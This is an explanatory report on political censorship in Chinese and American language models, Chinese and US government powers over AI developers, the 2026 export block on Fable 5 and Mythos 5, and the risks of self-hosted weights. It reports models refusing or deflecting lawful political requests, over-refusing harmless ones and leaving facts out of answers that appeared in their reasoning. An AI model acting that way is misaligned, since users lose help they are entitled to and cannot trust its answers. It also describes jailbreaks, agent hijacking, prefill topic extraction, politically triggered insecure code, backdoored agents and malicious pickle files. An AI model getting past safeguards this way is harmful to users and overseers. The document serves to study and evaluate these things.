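General caution cannot explain these differences, because the requests were otherwise identical. In one case, Kimi gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

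The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed calls to collective action more readily than criticism. The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify these requests instead of acting on them, three of the four recognised about 95% of them as mere criticism, so the refusals did not come from an inability to tell criticism from organising.

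Counting refusals misses part of the restriction, because models also deflect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the answers in Chinese were deflections, compared with 2% in English. For example, the models sent users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, separates "hard" censorship (outright refusal) from "soft" censorship (evasion) and reports both.

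Pan and Xu had found more refusals in Chinese than in English, the opposite of Liu's result. They tested mostly older models and mostly asked for facts, whereas Liu's team asked for practical help. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

National averages are less reliable than comparisons within a model. Liu and colleagues also measured how much more often models refused harmful political requests than similarly harmful non-political ones. This difference was 18.4 percentage points larger for the four Chinese models than for the other four. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a gap at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the gap between the Chinese models and the others.

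*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark about information operations, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's V4 models. It compares how often models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China, like those in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless political requests and 18% of those critical of China. Compliance with the China requests was 55 percentage points lower for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 points lower for Kimi K3, but less than ten points lower for ten of the 19 models tested.

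Moonshot's service also rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts outright, so part of the restriction on Kimi K3 comes from the service, not the model. Testing a model through its developer's own service can therefore overstate how much training restricted the model.

### Making a model list its forbidden topics

Rager and colleagues tried to get the list of forbidden topics from the model itself rather than guess it. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, such as a sentence about remembering a list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. Software removed duplicate topics, had the model write six requests about each new one, and then submitted them. A topic counted as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. Each confirmed topic then became a starting point for finding others.

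Tulu 3's forbidden topics are public. This method found 83% of them, and simply asking the model found 77%. The difference was greater for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on the outputs of the full R1. Asking directly revealed none of this model's restrictions on Chinese politics, while the method found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, protests, human rights and several other subjects. The original Llama 3.3 did not refuse to discuss these subjects, so the restrictions almost certainly came from DeepSeek's training.

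Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals they examined. It also did this in some short, harmless answers and in longer ones that followed the Chinese government's position. The team took this as a sign that the model had memorised such answers.

The method cannot distinguish refusals the developer intended from those the model learned by accident. It detects only refusals, so it would miss a slanted answer. It also requires a service that lets the user write the start of the model's response, which most commercial services did not allow.

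### Slanted answers and the US government's tests

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate because they left out the essential facts. In Chinese, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate in this way, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer might be deliberate, but a model could also make it up because its censored training text contained very little about Liu.

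If a fact appears in a model's written reasoning but not in its answer, the model left it out despite knowing it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. On nearly all of them, more of the relevant keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the answer, though reasoning is often longer, which could account for some of the difference.

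The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST, has tested whether Chinese models agree with the Chinese government's claims. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

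The test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of CCP talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference is fourfold because the American rates are so low, and even in Chinese V3.1 agreed with only about one talking point in eight.

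CAISI calls its measure the CCP alignment score. For each question, it calculates the percentage of CCP talking points that the answer agrees with, and averages these percentages. If one answer agreed with one of four talking points and another with none, the score for the two would be (25% + 0%) / 2 = 12.5%.

By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Its score in Chinese was about the same as R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded the question set since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Waight and colleagues found that American models also answer more favourably to China's government in Chinese, so Chinese training text, rather than a rule Moonshot imposed, could explain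 some of Kimi's difference between languages.

CAISI's more recent reports contain less about political slant. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, May 2026) covers only capability and cost, so *InfoOps Bench* is better evidence about V4's political restrictions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) covers capability, resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse.

The alignment score measures agreement with only one government, so it would not detect an American model that repeated the US government's talking points. A refusal without further comment presumably scores zero because it repeats no talking points, so a model that refused every question this way would look uncensored. Kimi K2 Thinking's low English score is therefore consistent with the frequent English refusals that Liu and colleagues found in the later Kimi K2.6.

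CAISI also has an institutional interest in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates". A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy has criticised the programme in Just Security, writing that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive.

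### Weak defences are not restrictions

CAISI's DeepSeek summary lists censorship alongside two findings about attacks. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions intended to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

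These are security failures, and neither result suggests that DeepSeek wanted its models to be vulnerable. A model that is easy to jailbreak is also less restricted in practice, including on politics. Liu and colleagues used software to reword English political requests that the Chinese models had refused, and got answers to 74.5% of them. Not all Chinese models have weak defences. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, although CAISI's automated search for new attacks had more success.

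### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's finding is unusual because it concerns users who did not ask about politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 coding tasks, adding a short description of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times for each of 121 variations, for 30,250 prompts in all. It ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

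R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% (8.2 percentage points), or about 20 more vulnerable programs in the 250 responses to the Tibet description. CrowdStrike singled out this result from 121 variations, so it probably overstates the typical effect. However, CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

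Another AI model rated the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 responses that a person had also rated. Its 9% error rate is slightly larger than the effect, but the errors would create a false difference only if the model rated code for Tibet or the Uyghurs more harshly than other code.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 produced one with a sign-up form and a page for managing users, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anybody could open that page and see the users' data. The team repeated the test several times and found severe flaws each time. R1's websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

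R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike had run the model without any outside filter, so it concluded that this refusal must be in the weights.

CrowdStrike is more cautious about the cause of the insecure code, which it says it lacks the information to determine. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. If political training taught R1 to associate the Uyghurs with something bad, mentioning them might make it behave badly in general, including when it writes code.

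A simpler possibility is that irrelevant details in a prompt make any model's code worse. CrowdStrike's report does not rule this out, because it gives the Western models' baseline rates but not their rates with the political words. The small size of the effect also makes a planted backdoor less likely, since a saboteur would normally want more than eight extra failures per hundred attempts, though one who cared most about deniability might accept that.

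No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI incident database entry published two months before the full report, describes CrowdStrike's own work. *SecDrift* (2026) tests a related question, whether naming the industry that code is for changes its security. The industry had no consistent effect, but the choice of model did. R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, so its results are hard to interpret. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from attention to such flaws, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the experiment with the political words included.

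### Restrictions in American models

American developers publish rules against helping with weapons, hacking and other dangerous activities, and train their models to refuse such requests. On these subjects their models are often more restricted than Chinese ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 also refused none of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. In joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this kind of work either, according to NIST.

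These restrictions can hinder legitimate work. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards around the models turned off, partly to reduce refusals. The publicly available versions have those safeguards on, so a customer doing security research may get less from them than the scores suggest.

There is also some evidence that models refuse harmless requests on political subjects, which is known as over-refusal. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the requests involving harmless political claims, compared with 96% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's compliance was higher, at 83%, when the claims were critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* attributes Claude's lower compliance on harmless claims to broad political caution.

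There is less independent evidence on whether American models favour one side. Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026), but a developer that writes and marks its own test has an interest in the result. Independent tests are more credible but narrower. CAISI's score, for example, shows only that American models seldom repeat the CCP's talking points.

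Liu's experiment shows that American models can also treat a request differently because of the country it concerns. The models refused 22.9% of requests for lawful political help in China and almost none of the same requests elsewhere. They may have learned to be careful because political organising in China can lead to arrest, or they may have picked up the pattern from their training text. A buyer who had read only the developers' published rules on weapons and hacking would not see either explanation.

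## What can a government make a developer do?

Chinese models probably refuse some political requests partly because Chinese law requires it. The law can also require a developer to do things that no test of a model's answers would reveal, such as handing over a customer's prompts. A government can hold four powers over a developer: to obtain its users' data, to dictate what its models may say, to learn of security flaws before customers do, and to stop its sales or force it to supply. China and the United States both hold versions of most of these powers, and a buyer in a third country may have to deal with either government.

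Rules on content affect everyone who uses a model's weights, wherever they run them. A demand for user data or an order to stop supply mainly affects people who use the model through the developer's own service.

### Chinese demands for data

The best-known Chinese power is in the National Intelligence Law, which took effect on 28 June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation", according to the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The duty applies to a company whatever it sells, so it covers a Chinese developer even if all its customers are abroad, but it does not obviously cover an American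 company that hosts that developer's weights on American servers.

The law's written penalties are mild. Under Article 28, the authorities can warn someone who obstructs intelligence work, detain them for up to 15 days, recommend that their employer discipline them, and prosecute if the conduct amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for companies and doesn't specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction.

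Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies, after internal approval, demand data to protect national security or investigate crime. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and its responsible managers face smaller fines. The law covers data that companies handle in China, including a foreign customer's prompts if the developer processes them on Chinese servers. Article 36 requires a company to get official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

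Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) also requires internet service providers to help state security agencies investigate espionage. The 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security interests, according to a notice to companies from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023). Chinese law also defines the purposes of national security broadly. Article 1 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2015) includes defending the "people's democratic dictatorship" and the socialist system.

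Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin relied on laws of this kind in the US order against DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports his argument that DeepSeek's models store data on servers in China, where the government has wide latitude to obtain it. That is a reasonable reading of the law for DeepSeek's own app and interface, but it doesn't apply to self-hosted weights.

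### Chinese rules on content and security flaws

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service, and other laws provide for fines.

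Article 14 is the part of the measures that most directly affects a model's weights. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by methods such as further training, and report to the authorities. This public legal duty can require a provider to retrain a model for political reasons, among others.

China's generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover a model released only abroad. But companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also serve Chinese users, and training one model costs less than training two, so the measures can also affect the weights that foreigners download.

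Regulators assess services partly against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended and carries no penalties of its own, but a provider that ignores it risks failing the security assessment that many public services need. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set numerical thresholds. A developer had to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or "unhealthy". It also had to test the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

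The permitted questions included some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refused everything political would fail. This gives developers a reason to train models to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

The third power comes from China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities. A company in China that supplies software or hardware must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. If a patch takes 30 days, the ministry has the details for about four weeks before customers can protect themselves. The rules also forbid anyone to pass details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. They clearly cover the software that runs a model, but it is less certain whether they cover jailbreaks or flaws in the weights.

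| Chinese law or standard | Who must comply | Does it reach products offered only abroad? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Every organisation and citizen | Yes, if the developer is Chinese | For obstruction: warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organisations that handle data in China | Yes, if the developer handles the data in China | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
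| 2021 vulnerability rules | Suppliers of software and hardware in China | Probably, since the rules make no exception for exports | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
| 2023 generative AI measures | Providers of services to the mainland public | No | Warning, correction or suspension, plus fines under other laws |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Nobody directly; regulators use it in assessments | No | None of its own |

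### Could a Chinese company refuse?

Scholars and officials disagree about how much an intelligence agency can demand under the National Intelligence Law. Soon after the law passed, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an essay published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic and states that citizens have a duty to cooperate. On this reading, a company has no obvious ground for refusing a demand. Article 7 covers everyone, Article 14 does not list the kinds of help an agency may require, and anyone who receives a demand must keep it secret.

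Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded the website China Law Translate, reads the text more narrowly and warns against inferring from it what happens in practice. Several articles support a narrower reading. Intelligence work must follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations (Article 8), and agencies must not exceed their powers (Article 19). Articles 16 and 17 list some specific powers, such as entering restricted places, questioning people, consulting files and requisitioning vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. None of these articles mentions changing a product.

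The drafting history can support either side. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, which reproduces much of Tanner's article, compares the final law with a draft from the previous month. It finds that the drafters softened some requirements but also made it less clear who was subject to them.

The effect of Article 7 depends largely on what "in accordance with the law" means. If an agency needs a separate legal basis for each kind of demand, the article adds little to statutes such as the Data Security Law. If the demand must only come through official channels, the phrase hardly limits it. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended the law in the Financial Times. In reply, *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) placed the law in a long and bloody history of telling ordinary citizens to defend the nation from unspecified threats. Both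 sides have interests in this dispute, since intelligence services exist partly to warn about foreign espionage and Gu works at a state university.

The wording of Article 7 may matter less than this debate suggests, because a Chinese agency can also put pressure on a company through its licences, its managers' careers or the Communist Party. If that pressure works, the breadth of the statute has little effect on the agency's power or on customers' protection. A buyer would learn more from examples of companies that refused a demand and stayed in business than from Article 7, but no Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have done this.

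### Has a government ordered a change to a model?

There is no publicly documented case of either government ordering a developer to put hidden behaviour into a model. Silicon Sands News, an investor newsletter, reports no public evidence of a backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. This gives a buyer only limited reassurance, because a Chinese developer that received such an order from an intelligence agency would have to keep it secret.

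Governments have pressed for changes more openly, as with China's requirement that developers retrain a model after it produces illegal output. In the closest American court case, the FBI obtained an order in 2016 for Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether the law allows such orders, so an American developer could contest one but could not be sure of winning.

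### American powers over a foreign buyer's supplier

Foreigners also have reason to worry about American demands for data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. Officials do not need a warrant for each target. A special court approves the general rules, usually once a year, and the government then sends directives to providers. Providers that ignore these directives risk being held in contempt of court. The government counted 268,590 targets in 2023.

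A company that stores and processes customers' prompts probably counts as a provider, because the definition is broad and Congress widened it in 2024. Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and the 2024 extension ran until April 2026, so a buyer needs to check the current terms.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 mostly matters in criminal investigations. It requires American providers to hand over data they control even when it is stored in another country, so a German customer can't avoid it by choosing an American company's servers in Frankfurt. Investigators still need a legal order, normally a judge's warrant for the content of messages. China's Data Security Law has no equally explicit provision for data stored abroad, although a Chinese parent company could come under pressure to retrieve it.

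The United States has much less power over content, because the First Amendment protects American developers from most orders about their models' output. The federal government has more influence as a customer. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that meet its tests of accuracy and ideological neutrality, but the order doesn't bind developers that don't sell to the government.

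American law also has no general equivalent of China's two-day rule for reporting software flaws. Agencies that discover flaws use an internal review to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaws for their own use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before giving other partners access. This could let the government learn about a model's weaknesses before foreign customers use it.

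The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other customers' orders. For a foreign buyer, the most likely effect would be a shortage of capacity. Wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. It is unsettled whether the government could use the act to make a developer build a different product, such as a model without certain safeguards, though officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

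### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut off foreign access to two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on defensive security.

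On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

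Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials preparing the June executive order had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

#### Two accounts of the danger

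The directive came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its first statement, Anthropic wrote that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

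The administration described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

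Outsiders got much of their technical detail from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Its claim about other models is at least partly testable, since Kimi is available to anyone. The government could have supported its account by publishing the evidence, but the letter did not even identify the flaw.

#### What changed before access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

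In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The product that foreign customers got back was therefore somewhat more restricted than the one they had lost. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

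Anthropic also agreed to give the US government some of the other powers. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks, and to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The company already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days because it considered this necessary for investigating jailbreaks. Keeping prompts for that long also gives a company more to hand over if an agency demands them.

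The June executive order had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the directive amounted to the compulsory approval system the order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary one. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questioned how voluntary pre-release review could be when Anthropic had taken part and still faced export controls. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Such requests have no clear statutory limits, and a court has little to review if the company agrees.

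### Is a chatbot's reply an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters to block chip sales to China and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

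The letter cited two legal grounds. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second ground could justify banning a Canadian nurse from using Fable, although Commerce could argue that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell her from a Russian military intelligence officer.

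For export controls to apply, something must also be exported. The model's weights are the clearest candidate, but customers of a hosted service never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

The model's answers might also count as controlled technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Detailed help with a cyberattack might fit that definition. Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter imposed the requirement on the models themselves and didn't identify any dangerous answers or the items they might help to build.

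Access to a running model is the hardest to fit within existing law. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

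The government's best argument for controlling access to a model is probably that access allows distillation. A foreign laboratory that can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers could gradually acquire some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. This comparison with ordinary software weakens the government's argument, but copying a model's abilities through distillation may be more practical than recovering source code through reverse engineering.

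On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. Silicon Sands News reports that the department kept the right to reimpose them.

### China's plans to limit foreign access

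In July 2026, Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing possible limits on this access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Its three sources were anonymous, and neither the companies nor the ministry commented. Two of the sources mentioned restrictions on both closed and more open models, and two thought the rules might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether the government would adopt any restrictions.

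Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources told Reuters that officials worried that Washington might use Mythos to find software flaws and exploit them against China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gave a less confrontational explanation in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. He said Beijing will have to accept that some of its own models will eventually become dangerous.

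China has used existing powers to keep AI technology in the country. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The authorities had also investigated possible breaches of export control law by several start-ups that had moved abroad, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. China has required licences for some exports of AI technology since 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of restricted technologies.

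A ban on hosted services would affect foreign customers much as the Fable directive did. A ban on releasing weights would affect them more slowly, because they could keep the versions they had but would not get new ones. It would also hurt China, whose companies have won foreign users largely through open-weight models. This may be one reason the sources described limits on only the most advanced systems.

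### Courts and secrecy

The two legal systems differ more in how a developer can resist a demand than in what the government can ask for.

| Demand | Who approves it first | How the developer can object | What customers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence or data demand | The agencies themselves | Complaint to the authorities about abuse of power | Little, if the demand concerns intelligence work |
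| Section 702 directive | A special court approves the general rules but not each target | Challenge before the same court, largely in secret | Approximate totals, if the developer publishes them |
| US criminal warrant for content | A judge | Motion in court | The developer can tell the customer unless a court forbids it |
| US "is informed" letter | Commerce, without a court | Lawsuit, with limited grounds for review | Whatever the developer discloses |

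Article 27 of China's National Intelligence Law gives companies and individuals a right to complain about agencies that exceed their powers, and forbids retaliation. But complaints go to "relevant authorities", and the article does not provide for a hearing before an independent judge. China's general law for suing government bodies might help a company contest a fine, but using it against an intelligence agency would be much riskier because the courts answer to the Party.

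American companies have challenged secret demands, though not always successfully. Yahoo contested directives under a predecessor of Section 702 and lost in 2008 before a secret appeals court. The public didn't learn until 2014 that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day. Companies have less legal protection against export controls than against many other kinds of regulation, because the 2018 statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what the statute allows, as Legion did.

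Anthropic announced its letter within hours, and Bloomberg published it four days later. These disclosures helped foreign customers understand why the service had stopped. But a directive to hand over a foreign customer's prompts would require the developer to keep it secret, so the customer would probably never hear about it.

Foreigners also have weaker rights than Americans under US surveillance law. In 2020 the European Union's highest court found that Section 702 left Europeans without an adequate way to challenge surveillance, and struck down the agreement that many companies had used to send data to the United States. The US government created a review court in 2022. A European who complains to it receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies that an agency collected their data.

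## Does running or retraining the model yourself remove the risk?

A developer cannot reach a buyer who runs its open-weight model on hardware with no outside connection, so a government order that works through the developer largely cannot affect that buyer either. This is the strongest argument for using open-weight models from countries the buyer distrusts. Silicon Sands News, citing the US think tank CSIS, says that a model does not automatically send anything back to its maker even when it runs on another company's servers.

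The argument is sound, but it covers only what the developer can do after release. The downloaded weights still contain anything that training put into them.

| Risk | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | Buyer's own disconnected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer receives every prompt | The host receives every prompt | Prompts stay with the buyer |
| Remote change or shut-off | The developer can do either at any time | The host can do either | Nobody outside can do either |
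| Malicious code in model files | Runs on the developer's machines | Runs on the host's machines, where it could expose prompts | Runs on the buyer's machines |
| Trained-in restrictions | Present, often with extra filters | Present | Present, but the buyer can retrain the model |
| Backdoors | Present if anyone planted one; the buyer can only test prompts | Present if anyone planted one; anybody can examine the published weights | Present if anyone planted one; the buyer can scan the weights and confine the model |
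| Dependence on future versions | The developer decides when to replace or retire a version | The developer must publish a new version and the host must offer it | The old copy keeps working, but new ones depend on the developer |

The last column assumes that the hardware is disconnected from the internet. An agent can run commands, so a self-hosted agent with a backdoor and an internet connection could still download an attacker's program, as the test models built by Hu and colleagues did. Coding agents often need a connection to fetch software libraries, and a buyer who allows that connection loses part of the protection.

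### Code that runs when a model file opens

A downloaded model is a folder that holds the weights, some settings and occasionally helper scripts. Developers have often saved weights with pickle, a format from the Python programming language that can store almost any object a program uses. A pickle file can include instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. An attacker can add any command to those instructions, and it will run before the model produces any output.

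In early 2024 David Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, documented over 100 models on Hugging Face that abused this feature, according to Silicon Sands News. One of them connected to an outside address and gave the attacker control of the machine. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, cites a JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code out of more than a million, or less than 0.04%. By April 2025, a scan by Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or nearly 4%. That scan counted anything unsafe or suspicious, and most of the flagged models may be harmless. All three security companies benefit from concern about such files.

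The main remedy is a format called safetensors, which stores the weights as plain data with no executable code. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. A buyer who accepts only safetensors files therefore avoids the risk of malicious code in pickle files.

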